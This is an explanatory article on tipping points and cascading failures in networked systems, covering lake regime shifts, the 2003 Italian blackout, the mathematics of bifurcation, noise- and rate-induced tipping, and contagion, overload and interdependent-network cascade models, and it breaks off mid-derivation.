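# Tipping points and cascading failures in networked systems as a model of sudden catastrophe

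## What are tipping points and cascading failures?

A tipping point is a threshold at which a small further change causes a system's own feedbacks to push it into a different state, a shift that is hard to reverse. In a cascading failure, the failure of some parts of a network causes others to fail, which then cause still more to fail. Either process can turn a small disturbance into a large and sudden loss. Scientists have used the two ideas to explain dying coral reefs, bank panics and national blackouts, and people who study global catastrophe have adopted them.

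### A lake and a power line

Many shallow lakes start out clear, with plants growing across the bottom. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001), a review of abrupt changes in lakes, reefs, woodlands, deserts and oceans, describes how these lakes stay almost as clear while human activity adds nutrients year after year, until the nutrients pass a critical level. Then the water turns murky and most of the plants disappear. Bringing the nutrients back down to that level is usually not enough to clear the water again. In Lake Veluwe, in the Netherlands, the stoneworts (large, plant-like algae that grow on the lake bed) collapsed in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus rose. They came back in the 1990s, after phosphorus had been gradually reduced to well below the level at which they had vanished.

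The other case took less than half an hour. UCTE, the body that then coordinated the grids of continental Europe, describes it in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). At 03:01 that day, a high-voltage line in Switzerland discharged into a tree and shut off. Its power moved at once to other lines, and the nearest could bear its new load for only about fifteen minutes. The operators did not know about this limit. After ten minutes the Swiss control centre telephoned Rome and asked Italy to cut its imports by 300 megawatts. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the cut was too small. At 03:25 the second line, which had probably heated up and sagged, also discharged into a tree. About 12 seconds later the remaining lines into Italy had disconnected, almost simultaneously, and the Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after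 that. There was no storm or attack, and the grid had complied with its security rules until the first line failed.

### The ball in the valley

The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that describe its condition at a given moment. For a lake, these might be the murkiness of the water and the amount of plant life. An *equilibrium* is a state that persists as long as nothing disturbs it. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, and unstable if a small push can drive the system away from it. Outside conditions, such as the inflow of nutrients, affect the state and often change much more slowly than the state can.

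A *feedback* exists when a change in a system's state influences how that state changes next. Negative feedback works against the change, as a thermostat does, while positive feedback produces more of the same change. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes positive feedback in a lake. Plants hold the sediment down, take up nutrients, and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae from the fish that would eat them. This keeps the water clear, which lets in the light that the plants need. Murky water also maintains itself, because plants cannot grow in it. Without them, waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud, fish eat the grazers, and algae multiply. Such a loop eventually stops, if only because the algae run out of nutrients. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) lists three general ingredients that together can give a system a second stable state: a positive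 feedback, a negative feedback that keeps the whole system within bounds, and some non-linearity, meaning that effects are out of proportion to causes.

Most writers on the subject explain the rest by picturing a ball rolling over a landscape of hills and valleys. The ball's position represents the state of the system, and outside conditions shape the landscape. Each valley floor is a stable equilibrium. The hilltop between two valleys is an unstable one, where the ball could balance but would roll off at the slightest touch. A lake with few nutrients has a single valley, the clear state, and a lake with a great many has only the murky one. At levels in between, both valleys exist, and the lake's history determines which one the ball is in.

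As conditions slowly worsen, the ball's valley gets shallower until it disappears and can no longer hold the ball. The point at which it disappears is the tipping point in the strict sense. Mathematicians call it a *bifurcation*, which is any value of a condition at which the number or stability of the equilibria changes. A shock can also throw the ball over the hill beside the valley while the valley is still there. In 1947 a hurricane wiped out the water plants of Lake Apopka in Florida, and Scheffer and colleagues think this probably triggered the collapse of its water quality. Gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had already made the lake more vulnerable to a storm it might once have survived.

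The size of the valley measures the system's *resilience*, which is the largest disturbance it can absorb and still return to its former state. The idea goes back to Holling (1973), whose *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* distinguished it from stability, meaning how quickly and smoothly a system settles down after a disturbance. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect of the forests of eastern Canada. It had broken out six times since the early 1700s, killing large numbers of fir trees, and was exceedingly rare in between. Its population is very unstable, yet insect and forest have persisted together, and Holling argued that they persist because the swings renew the forest. The opposite case is more worrying for anyone watching a system from outside, because a lake or a fishery can look steady while its valley shrinks.

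The word "resilience" has since taken on other meanings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Network Resilience*, count more than 70 definitions in the scientific literature, and engineers often use the word to mean speed of recovery. Holling's sense is the useful one for questions about tipping.

What happened in Lake Veluwe is called *hysteresis*. Once the ball is in the murky valley, it stays there as conditions improve, even past the point where it fell in, until that valley disappears. Undoing the shift therefore requires pushing conditions back well beyond the level at which it occurred. Experiments on whole lakes have shown that temporarily removing much of the fish population can sometimes knock the ball back into the clear valley sooner, provided the nutrient level is not too high.

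Many people use "tipping point" more loosely than this. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) gives one generic definition, which requires only that a small change in a system's parameters can lead to a significant change in its properties; authors often add abruptness and irreversibility. The looser usage causes trouble because a system can change a great deal over a narrow range of conditions without having a second stable state. Such a system returns by the same path when the conditions are reversed. Scheffer and colleagues warn that observing a large shift does not prove that two stable states exist. Finding a positive feedback does not prove it either, since a weak one may only make a smooth response somewhat steeper. In their view, the best cases combine repeated shifts, known feedbacks that hold each state in place, and a model showing that those feedbacks could plausibly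 produce the data. It is therefore much easier to find evidence that a change was sudden than evidence that it will be hard to undo.

### Networks and cascades

A *network* is a set of units, called *nodes*, connected by *links*. A node's *degree* is the number of links it has. In a financial network, the nodes might be banks and the links loans. In a power grid, the nodes might be substations and the links the lines between them, though someone studying overloads could equally treat each line as a node and link it to the lines that take up its load. Schweitzer (2026) points out in *Resilience* that a node may enclose an entire subsystem, so a whole lake or a national economy can be a single node in a wider network. Networks are *interdependent* when the nodes of one need the nodes of another in order to work, as when a power station depends on a telecommunications system that itself runs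 on electricity.

A cascade spreads only if the failure of one node can cause others to fail. In Switzerland, failures spread through load. Each line that disconnected left more power for the others to carry, which made them more likely to fail. This is also a positive feedback, and spare capacity interrupts it. Other cascades spread through unpaid debts or missing supplies, and models differ in the rule they assume for how failures spread.

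*Systemic risk* is the risk that a local failure spreads in this way until the whole system stops working. Schweitzer uses the term more broadly, for any shock that can affect an entire system, but distinguishes shocks that come from outside from failures whose conditions the system itself creates. An earthquake is the first kind, because collapsing buildings do not make further earthquakes more likely. A failing grid and a banking crisis are the second. Records of past earthquakes above a given size give a fair idea of how much of a city to expect to lose, but estimating how far a cascade will spread requires knowing how the parts of the system affect one another.

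### Two processes that people often merge

A system can tip without any network, even if it has only one moving part. The mathematician Christopher Zeeman built a toy that shows this, which he describes in *Catastrophe Theory*, a 1976 article for *Scientific American*. A cardboard disk turns on a pin, with two rubber bands attached near its rim. The far end of one band is fixed to a board, and the experimenter slowly moves the far end of the other by hand. The disk mostly turns smoothly, but at certain positions of the hand it suddenly swings to the other side. If the hand then retraces its path, the disk swings back only after the hand has passed the position where it first swung. The sudden swing is a tipping point, and the delay in swinging back is called hysteresis.

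A cascade can spread even when no component has two stable states. Suppose that every line in a power grid disconnects when its load exceeds a fixed limit. Whether a line works then depends only on its current load, not on its history, so there is no hysteresis. The lines can still fail one after another. In simple models, failed lines stay down only because the models leave out repairs.

The distinction is a little less clear in real grids. After the first Swiss line failed, several automatic attempts and one manual attempt to reconnect it were unsuccessful. UCTE attributed this to the heavy loads on the remaining lines, which had pulled the alternating current at the two ends of the dead line too far out of step for a protective device to allow reconnection. Conditions in the surrounding network prevented the line from being restored, which is a small example of how the two processes can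 combine.

Tipping points and cascading failures combine most obviously when the nodes themselves can tip. In *Coupled catastrophes*, Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014) studied a chain of three systems, each with two stable states, in which the first influences the second and the second influences the third. In their equations, if the link between the first two is weak and the first has not tipped, the second tips when the pressure on it reaches about 0.44 (in arbitrary units). When the first tips, that threshold drops to about 0.27. If the pressure on the second system is already between these values, it tips at once. If the pressure is below 0.27, the second system does not tip, but it is now much closer to its threshold.

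In this model, unlike in ordinary cascade models, a collapse can also hop over a system that looks healthy throughout. The middle system may shift a little within its own valley, without tipping, and this may be enough to tip the third if it was already close to the edge. Brummitt and colleagues looked for hops in the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in December 2010, and found that protests mostly spread locally but sometimes seemed to skip a country. That evidence is suggestive at best, because a protest that appears to have jumped a border may have had causes of its own. Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, find that an upstream system is especially likely to tip a downstream one that evolves much faster.

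Tipping and cascading also combine when the network as a whole has a working state and a failed state. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so a working grid helps keep itself running and a failed one tends to stay down. UCTE noted that Italy might have restored power faster if more generating units had been able to start without outside power, or to keep running on their own supply when the grid went down. In the landscape picture, the ball is now the whole network, and the cascade carries it from one valley to the other. Some researchers have made this picture exact for certain classes of network. Liu and colleagues describe a method that reduces the equations of a large network to a single equation with its own tipping point, which makes it possible to study how the density of links or their uneven distribution helps the network withstand change.

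### Where the ideas came from

The phrase "tipping point" comes partly from sociology, where it described the changing ethnic make-up of American neighbourhoods, according to *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate*. The mathematics of sudden jumps became famous as catastrophe theory, which René Thom presented in a 1972 book and Zeeman popularised. Thom proved that processes with no more than four controlling factors have just seven basic forms of jump. Zeeman applied these forms to aggressive dogs, quarrels and self-pity. The theory lost most of its influence after critics objected to such extensive use, though Brummitt and colleagues still build on one of the seven forms. Holling's 1973 paper brought the idea of valleys and their boundaries into ecology. Physics contributed the study of phase transitions, such as the freezing of water, in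 which vast numbers of interacting particles change their arrangement together. It also distinguishes *continuous* transitions, in which the working part of a network shrinks smoothly to nothing, from *discontinuous* ones, in which it drops in a single jump. Around 2000, data on the internet, power grids and the chemistry of cells gave rise to network science. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues brought the vocabulary of tipping into climate research. According to *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025), they formally defined the tipping point and introduced the *tipping element*, a part of the Earth system of roughly subcontinental size or larger that can tip.

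### Why sudden transitions matter for global catastrophe

*Global catastrophic risk* is the risk of extreme worldwide loss. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity, which today would mean more than 800 million people. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A lake turning murky or a day without electricity is far less severe than either, but people who worry about global catastrophe are interested in such events because of how they unfold.

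In these failures, the damage is out of proportion to the trigger. A tree in Switzerland caused a blackout in Italy, so a list of dangers that ranks triggers by size would have missed it. There is little time to respond. The Swiss operators had about fifteen minutes to relieve the second line but took ten to call Rome. Once that line failed, the next stage took 12 seconds, too short for a telephone call. Recovery is also slow. Most of northern Italy had power again before 08:00, but Sicily did not until 21:40, about eighteen hours after the collapse. Lake Veluwe took about two decades to recover.

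Slow recovery matters differently for global and existential catastrophes. If food or medicine stopped moving around the world, each week of delay would add to the deaths, so slow recovery alone could help turn a disruption into a global catastrophe. An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, and hysteresis does not establish permanence. It means that conditions must improve beyond the point at which the system collapsed before it recovers, as they eventually did in Lake Veluwe. An argument that a cascade would lead to human extinction or permanent collapse must also explain why survivors could not rebuild.

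## Why can a slow change cause a sudden jump?

The sudden clouding of Lake Veluwe and its late recovery both have a counterpart in one short equation:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, a is the outside stress, and dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. For a lake, x could stand for murkiness and a for the inflow of nutrients, though the numbers below are in arbitrary units and are not real concentrations. The term x is a positive feedback, which pushes x away from zero. The term −x³ is a negative feedback, which pushes x back toward zero. It is weak near zero but outweighs the positive feedback when x is above 1 or below −1, so x cannot grow without limit in either direction.

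### Finding the threshold

At an equilibrium dx/dt is zero, so a = x³ − x. With no stress (a = 0), this has three solutions: −1, 0 and 1. An equilibrium is stable if x returns to it after a small nudge. If x moves from 0 to 0.1, dx/dt becomes 0.099, so x keeps rising and the equilibrium at 0 is unstable. If x moves from −1 to −0.9, dx/dt becomes −0.171 and x falls back. More generally, an equilibrium is stable if 1 − 3x², the slope of the right-hand side, is negative there. Equilibria between −0.58 and 0.58 are therefore unstable, and those outside that range are stable.

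As a rises, the lower stable equilibrium creeps upward and the unstable one moves down to meet it.

| Stress a | Lower stable state | Unstable state | Upper stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | none | none |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 |
| 0.385 | −0.58 (about to vanish) | −0.58 (about to vanish) | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 1.19 |

The two equilibria meet where the slope is zero, at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. Substituting this into a = x³ − x gives a = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Beyond this threshold, dx/dt is positive all the way up to the one remaining equilibrium, so x climbs to about 1.15. Raising the stress from 0 to 0.385 moves x by only 0.42, but the slightest further increase moves it by 1.73. The change is sudden even though the stress rises slowly, because the system's feedback, rather than the stress, drives x from one equilibrium to the other.

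Reducing the stress to 0.38 does not bring x back, because the upper state still exists there and x is already in it. The upper state disappears only when a has fallen to −0.385, and x then drops from about 0.58 to −1.15. This is the hysteresis seen in Lake Veluwe, and in this model the two thresholds are 0.77 apart. A real stress often has a minimum. The inflow of nutrients to a lake, for example, cannot be negative. If the threshold for return lies below that minimum, removing the stress completely will not restore the old state.

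### When the feedback is too weak

A slow change causes a sudden jump only if the positive feedback is strong enough. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* uses a more general equation, which can be written here as dx/dt = a + bx − x³, where b is the strength of the feedback. The thresholds are at a = ±0.385b^1.5 and exist only if b is greater than zero. Halving b from 1 to 0.5 moves them in to ±0.136, so the system jumps under less stress but also recovers more easily.

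At b = 0 the two thresholds merge and the jump disappears. Each value of a then has one equilibrium, x = ∛a. This curve is still very steep near a = 0, where x goes from −0.22 to 0.22 as a goes from −0.01 to 0.01. But there is no hysteresis, and the curve is gentler for negative b.

The strength of the feedback, b, also affects how the system can return to the lower state. If managers could temporarily weaken b, lower a, and then let b recover, they could move the system from the upper state to the lower one without a jump and without lowering a to −0.385. It may not be possible to adjust a real feedback this way.

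### Three routes to a jump

In the worked equation, an equilibrium vanishes when the stress crosses a threshold. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this *bifurcation-induced tipping* and describes two other types. In *noise-induced tipping*, random fluctuations push the system out of an equilibrium that still exists. In *rate-induced tipping*, the equilibrium moves too fast for the system to follow.

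They show all three in a climate model with a single variable, the average surface temperature of the ocean. A colder planet has more ice, which reflects more sunlight and cools the planet further. When they slowly dim the sunlight, the warm equilibrium eventually disappears and the temperature collapses. When they hold the sunlight constant and add random fluctuations, the temperature can still collapse. For the third case, they remove the noise and gradually change how strongly the planet reflects sunlight, keeping the change within a range where the warm equilibrium always exists. The temperature moves away from the warm equilibrium but returns if the parameter controlling the speed of this change is 0.18 per year, and never returns if it is 0.19.

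### How long a random jump takes

The waiting time for a noise-induced jump depends on the height of the hill between the valleys. For the worked equation, the height of the landscape at each point is x⁴/4 − x²/2 − ax, and the state rolls downhill at a speed equal to the slope. With a = 0, the valley floor at x = −1 has height −0.25 and the hilltop at x = 0 has height 0, so the barrier is 0.25.

For weak noise, the average wait is given by Kramers' law, a formula that grew out of the study of chemical reactions:

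average wait ≈ C × e^(barrier height / ε)

Here ε measures the strength of the noise, and C depends on how sharply the valley floor and the hilltop curve. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the attempts to prove the formula, which did not fully succeed until 2004. If ε is 0.025, the state typically varies by about 0.11 around −1, while the hilltop is one unit away. C is about 4.4 and the barrier is ten times ε, so the average wait is about 98,000 units of time. Doubling ε cuts the average wait to about 660.

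Stress has an equally large effect on the average wait, because it lowers the barrier and the wait depends exponentially on the barrier's height. At a = 0.2, roughly halfway to the threshold, the barrier has shrunk to 0.08. With ε still at 0.025, the average wait is only about 150 units. If the stress rises slowly enough, a noisy system will therefore usually jump well before a reaches 0.385, the threshold by which it must jump.

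A jump can also happen while conditions stay the same. Noise gives the state small pushes in both directions, and most of them cancel out, until by chance enough line up to carry the state over the hill. Berglund cites a proof that, as the noise becomes very weak, the waiting times before a jump approach an exponential distribution. About a tenth of such systems would jump within the first tenth of the average wait, and more than a third would outlast the average. The time a system has already spent in its valley therefore doesn't make a jump more or less likely. Since the old valley is still there after a jump, noise can in principle also carry the system back.

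One proposed example is the alternation between warm and cold climates in the Earth's past. Ashwin and colleagues describe a study in which Sutera added noise to a simple climate model and obtained random switches about every 100,000 years, close to the average in the climate record. But the switches in the record also appear to follow a regular rhythm, which Ashwin and colleagues note is not explained by Sutera's analysis.

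A system with two valleys must eventually jump under the usual mathematical noise, which has no largest possible push. Real fluctuations may have a maximum size, and if it is small enough, the system never jumps. With a = 0 in the worked equation, fluctuations that never add more than 0.38 to the right-hand side can never move x out of the lower valley, because the lower equilibrium would remain even if the largest of them were applied permanently. Deser, Römer and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Chaotic Kramers' Law*, using a simplified model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water northward. They replaced random noise with fast but bounded chaotic fluctuations. Jumps like those from noise occurred only if the fluctuations were large enough, and the average waits then followed a version of Kramers' law. Whether a jump is inevitable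 can therefore depend on an assumption about extreme fluctuations that we cannot check with a short record.

### When conditions change too fast

*Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping (2015)* describes the third route as a valley that keeps its shape but moves. The worked equation shows why speed then matters. Suppose that the whole landscape slides to the left at a constant speed r, and let y be the position of the state relative to the landscape. The equation for y is

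dy/dt = r + y − y³

This is the original equation with a speed in place of the stress, so the threshold is the same. If the landscape slides more slowly than 0.385, the state follows the valley floor, a little behind it. If the landscape slides faster, the state falls behind until the hilltop passes underneath it, and the state ends up in the other valley. This happens because the side of the valley can push the state along at a speed of at most 0.385, which it reaches where the slope is steepest.

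Ashwin and colleagues make the same change of coordinates in a simpler equation, and they caution against confusing the result with bifurcation-induced tipping. The valley never disappears, but the system can no longer track it. In the original equation, by contrast, raising a cannot cause a rate-induced jump while a stays below 0.385. The lower valley floor stays below −0.58 and the hilltop stays above −0.58, so even an instant increase in stress leaves the state on the correct side of the hill.

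The best-known example is the "compost bomb", a runaway heating of peat soil. Microbes that decompose peat give off heat, and they work faster when warm. *Excitability in ramped systems* (Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues, 2010) analyses a model by Luke and Cox that tracks only soil temperature and soil carbon. Plant litter adds carbon at a constant rate. Microbes consume it, and each 10 °C of warming multiplies their rate of consumption per unit of carbon by 2.5. The soil loses heat to the air in proportion to the temperature difference between them.

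At any fixed air temperature this model has exactly one equilibrium, which is stable. At equilibrium the microbes consume carbon as fast as the litter supplies it, so they give off the same amount of heat in a warm climate as in a cold one, and the soil settles about 8 °C above the air. The equilibrium stock of carbon, however, is 2.5 times smaller for each 10 °C of warmth. If the air warms slowly, the microbes have time to reduce the stock. If it warms quickly, the soil reaches the new temperature with most of its old carbon still in place. The microbes then have more carbon than they would at equilibrium, and the extra heat they produce widens the gap between soil and air. Once the gap exceeds about 11 °C, a further degree of soil warming increases heat production more than heat loss, and the temperature runs away.

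With the values Wieczorek and colleagues chose, the critical rate is about 0.08 °C of warming per year. In their formula, this rate falls by a factor of 2.5 for every 10 °C colder the starting climate is, because cold soil loses its surplus carbon more slowly. *Rate‑Induced Tipping Points* (Wieczorek, 2013) describes some systems as having no critical level of outside conditions, only critical rates of change. A limit on total warming would not protect such a system if the warming happened too fast.

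The original model let the soil reach impossible temperatures. *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires* (O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek, 2022) corrects this by having the microbes die off when the soil becomes too hot. It uses realistic temperatures based on weather data from Cherskii, in northern Siberia. In one simulation, a single summer heatwave sends the soil into a hot state that lasts more than a decade and releases most of its carbon. In another, the air warms by 4 °C over 200 years, and the soil temperature jumps after only about 1.1 °C of warming. Afterwards the soil is cooler than at the start and takes more than a century to return to normal.

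The hot state is therefore temporary. The soil eventually returns to its only equilibrium, though this takes so long that the difference from a permanent change may matter little to anyone living through it. O'Sullivan and colleagues propose that such jumps are a main cause of "zombie fires", which smoulder under peat through the winter and reappear in spring. The usual explanation is that surface wildfires start them. The simulations agree well with a more detailed model of Siberian permafrost, but agreement between models does not show which explanation is right. Their model also treats the soil as a single box with one temperature and leaves out moisture. Measurements of peat heating up underground with no earlier surface fire would be much stronger evidence for their proposal.

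### Large shocks, cycles and long delays

*Tipping points in complex ecological systems* adds several more types to these three routes, though some of the additions overlap with the original three.

*Shock tipping* results from one large disturbance, such as the asteroid impact that led to a mass extinction about 65 million years ago. Several smaller shocks can have the same effect if each arrives before the system has recovered from the last. In a related type, the noise has a heavy-tailed distribution, meaning that very large pushes are far more common than under a bell curve. Kramers' law no longer applies, because a single push can carry the system across the hill. Tipping then depends on the distance to the far side and hardly at all on the hill's height. An analyst who assumed a bell curve might calculate a wait of 98,000 units even though one extreme year could tip the system.

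*Phase-dependent tipping* concerns systems that never settle at an equilibrium, such as predator and prey populations that rise and fall in cycles. Their sensitivity to disturbance depends on where they are in the cycle. A harsh winter that a population would survive at its peak might wipe it out at its low point. There may therefore be no single critical level of disturbance, only a probability of tipping that depends on timing.

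In *long-transient tipping*, a system jumps after a period in which it only appeared to be stable. The change in conditions that caused the jump may have happened long before, or there may have been no change. The worked equation can produce this kind of delay. Just above the threshold, the lower equilibrium no longer exists, but dx/dt is still tiny near where it was, so x stays there for a long time. If a exceeds the threshold by d, x takes about π/√(1.73d) units of time to pass through. If a is suddenly raised from 0 to 0.01 above the threshold, that is about 24 units, and with an excess of 0.0001 it is about 240. For comparison, a small disturbance at a = 0 shrinks by almost two-thirds in half a unit.

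An observer could watch such a system for a long time after the stress stops rising and mistakenly conclude that it has adapted. The delay also leaves time to act, because reducing the stress before x has moved far can still restore the old equilibrium. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* mentions coral reefs as a case where quick action might achieve this.

### What the mathematics leaves open

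The worked equation has two stable states because its positive feedback is strong enough, and with a different choice of b it would not have two. The equation proves that a slow change can cause a jump, but observation and experiment are needed to show whether a particular lake or ice sheet has a second state. Even then, observations made before a jump may not be enough. Small fluctuations around a valley floor reveal the shape of that valley and how quickly the system recovers, but very little about whether another valley lies beyond the hill.

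Locating a threshold is harder still. If a modeller estimates b at 1 when its true value is 0.8, they will expect the threshold at 0.385 when it is actually at 0.275. The shape of the equation also matters. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* points out that many ecological models give clearly different predictions when modellers replace one formula for how species interact with another of almost the same shape. Nobody knows how much this undermines the models' predictions about tipping.

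Most of the theory also leaves out space. In some models that include it, vegetation or other organisms rearrange into patterns as conditions worsen, and the collapse becomes gradual instead of abrupt. Differences between individuals might also smooth out a jump, though researchers understand this poorly.

A single equation also represents the whole system as one thing under one stress. Liu and colleagues object that real systems usually consist of many components, which influence one another with different strengths and often in only one direction. Even where researchers can reduce a network to a single equation, the equation gives little information about which component fails first or where the failure spreads next.

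## How can one failure bring down a whole network?

Every model of cascading failure needs a rule for how failure spreads from one node to another. In the three most influential models, a node fails because too many of its neighbours have failed, because it has to take over the load of failed nodes, or because it depends on a node in another network that has failed. Extra links protect a network under some rules and endanger it under others, and only some rules make the working part of the network vanish in a discontinuous jump.

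### Losing nodes without a cascade

For comparison, physicists have a simpler model called *percolation*, which removes nodes from a network and tracks which of the remaining ones are still connected to one another. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* that researchers use it to study failure because a network usually has to be connected to work, whatever its purpose. Researchers therefore treat the *giant component*, a connected cluster containing a sizeable share of all the nodes, as the working part of the network, and count nodes cut off from it as failed.

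Take a very large network whose links join nodes at random, with a mean degree of k. Suppose that a share p of the nodes survives a random removal, and let S be the share of the original nodes that ends up in the giant component. A node has on average kS neighbours in the giant component, and the chance that it has none is e^(−kS). To belong to the giant component, a node must survive the removal and have at least one such neighbour, so

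S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

When S is tiny, the right-hand side is about pkS. A solution above zero therefore exists only if pk is greater than 1, and the giant component disappears when p falls to 1/k. With four links per node, that happens when only 25% of the nodes survive. The giant component shrinks smoothly to that point, holding 9% of the nodes when 30% survive, 2% when 26% survive, and none at 25%.

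In some networks, a few nodes, called hubs, have very many links. These networks hold together even better when nodes are removed at random, because the hubs usually survive, but they fall apart quickly if someone removes the hubs first.

### Contagion from failed neighbours

In percolation, removing one node can make another fail only by cutting it off. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) added contagion. In this model, a node fails once the failed share of its neighbours reaches a threshold, and it never recovers. Watts intended the model to cover fads and social movements as well as infrastructure, and to explain why a small shock occasionally spreads throughout a system that has withstood many similar ones.

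Suppose every node has a threshold of 0.18. A node with five links fails as soon as one neighbour does, because one in five is 0.20. A node with six links survives one failed neighbour, because one in six is about 0.17, but fails after two. A node with 12 links fails only after three of its neighbours have. Watts calls a node *vulnerable* if a single failed neighbour makes it fail, which here means any node with five links or fewer.

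Early in a cascade, the failed nodes are so few that hardly any working node has two failed neighbours, so only vulnerable nodes can fail. Call each link from a failed node to a working one an exposure. The cascade grows if each exposure leads, on average, to more than one new exposure. Nodes with many links are more likely to be at the end of any given link, so the chance that an exposure reaches a node with m links is mP(m)/k, where P(m) is the share of nodes that have m links. If m is five or less, that node fails and exposes its other m − 1 neighbours. The average number of new exposures is therefore

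R = (1/k) × the sum of m(m − 1)P(m) over all m up to 5

and a global cascade, meaning one that takes in a sizeable share of even an infinitely large network, requires R to be greater than 1. For a random network, R works out to k times the share of nodes with three links or fewer.

| Mean degree k | New exposures per exposure, R |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

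R is above 1 only when the mean degree is between about 1.02 and 5.76. Below this range, almost every node is vulnerable, but the network is too fragmented for a failure to spread far. Above it, the network is well connected, but most nodes have so many working neighbours that losing one makes little difference.

Cascades near the sparse edge of the range come in all sizes, with a heavy-tailed distribution, whereas near the dense edge almost all of them are tiny and the rest are enormous. Nearly half the nodes are still vulnerable at a mean degree of 5.76, but sturdier nodes separate most of them into small clusters, so a random shock usually spreads very little. In rare cases it reaches the largest vulnerable cluster, and all of that cluster fails. Nodes with six or more links then start to have two or three failed neighbours, and the dense links that had protected the network carry the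 failure through nearly all of it.

Watts simulated 1,000 shocks to networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 connections each. That average is slightly above the limit beyond which the theory predicts no large cascades, but the limit is exact only for infinite networks. One shock brought down the whole system. It was no larger than the other 999, so a record of the earlier shocks would have suggested that the network was safe. Watts had too little data on real cascades to tell which of the model's two patterns they follow, if either.

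*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a rough rule that global cascades need a threshold below 1/k, where k is the mean degree. For a threshold of 0.18, this rules out global cascades above a mean degree of about 5.6, close to the more exact figure. With a disease, by contrast, more contacts make a large outbreak easier. One infectious contact is just as dangerous to someone with fifty contacts as to someone with five, whereas in Watts's model each extra working neighbour reduces the influence of a failed one.

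Differences between nodes can make a network more or less vulnerable to cascades. If thresholds vary from node to node, global cascades become possible over a wider range of networks, because some well-connected nodes now have low thresholds. If the number of links varies more, random shocks are less likely to start a global cascade, because the easily toppled nodes are poorly connected. A shock that hits a hub is then much more dangerous than one that hits an average node. These results assume a small initial shock. A large enough shock can start a cascade even in a network that would absorb any single failure, because it gives many nodes several failed neighbours at once.

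### Overload

The failures that cut Italy off in 2003 spread instead as load shifted from failed lines to the remaining ones. Suppose that five power lines share a load equally and that each can carry 100 units. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other four carry 100 each, which is exactly their limit, and they keep working. If each carries 81, about 1% more, the loss of one line leaves the others with 101.25 each, and all of them fail.

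The four remaining lines fail at the same time only because they are identical. If their capacities were 100, 130, 150 and 200, the load of 101.25 on each would knock out only the first. The other three would then carry 135 each, which would knock out the second. The last two would have to carry 202.5 each, so both would fail. Each failure adds more load to each surviving line than the previous failure did, because fewer lines are left to share it.

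Real lines do not share load equally, but *Attack vulnerability of power systems under an equal load redistribution model* (2018) reports that equal sharing captures the qualitative behaviour well. It also finds that attacks do the most damage when they target the lines with the highest product of load and spare capacity. When such a line fails, the others receive its load and can no longer use its spare capacity.

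*Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) takes the network's layout into account. In its model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them, and a node's load is the number of such paths that pass through it. A node's capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, so α is the safety margin. When a node fails, traffic takes new shortest paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity also fails, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

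Motter and Lai simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs. When nodes had 20% spare capacity, removing the one with the highest load shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with 100% spare capacity, more than a fifth of the network was lost. Removing a random node usually did almost no damage, because most nodes carry little traffic. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with only 5% spare capacity. A hub-heavy network with the same spare capacity and about as many links per node could shrink to less than a tenth of its size when its highest-load node was removed.

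When traffic reroutes after a failure, the next node to fail may be far away, whereas a failure in Watts's contagion model can topple only a direct neighbour. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies Motter and Lai's rule to the links of the British high-voltage grid and gives an example in which the lines that overload are a long way from the one that failed. However, electricity does not really follow shortest paths, as the rule assumes, so the example is better as an illustration of the rule than as a description of the British grid.

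### Dependence on another network

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modeled interdependent power and communications systems as two random networks, A and B, of equal size. Every node in A is paired with one node in B. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network.

Suppose that each network has a mean degree of 4 and that 40% of A's nodes fail at random. Their partners in B fail too, which leaves 60% of each network. The failures then go back and forth:

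1. Some of A's surviving nodes are now cut off from its giant component, and they fail. This leaves 53%.
2. Their partners in B fail, which cuts off further nodes in B and leaves 43%.
3. The partners of those nodes fail in A. More of A is cut off, leaving 39%.
4. The same happens in B, leaving 36%.

The damage continues because the two networks have different links, so nodes that are well connected in A can be isolated in B. The losses shrink at first, to about 1.4 percentage points per step when around 30% of the nodes are left. Then they grow again, and the last of the giant component disappears at the fifteenth step. If 62% of the nodes had survived the initial failure instead of 60%, the process would have stopped with 37% still working.

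The location of the threshold follows from a small change to the percolation formula. A node must now have a link to the working part in both networks. Since the two sets of links are independent, the chances multiply:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

Writing u for kS and rearranging gives the value of pk needed to sustain a giant component of a given size:

- **One network:** pk = u/(1 − e^(−u))
- **Two interdependent networks:** pk = u/(1 − e^(−u))²

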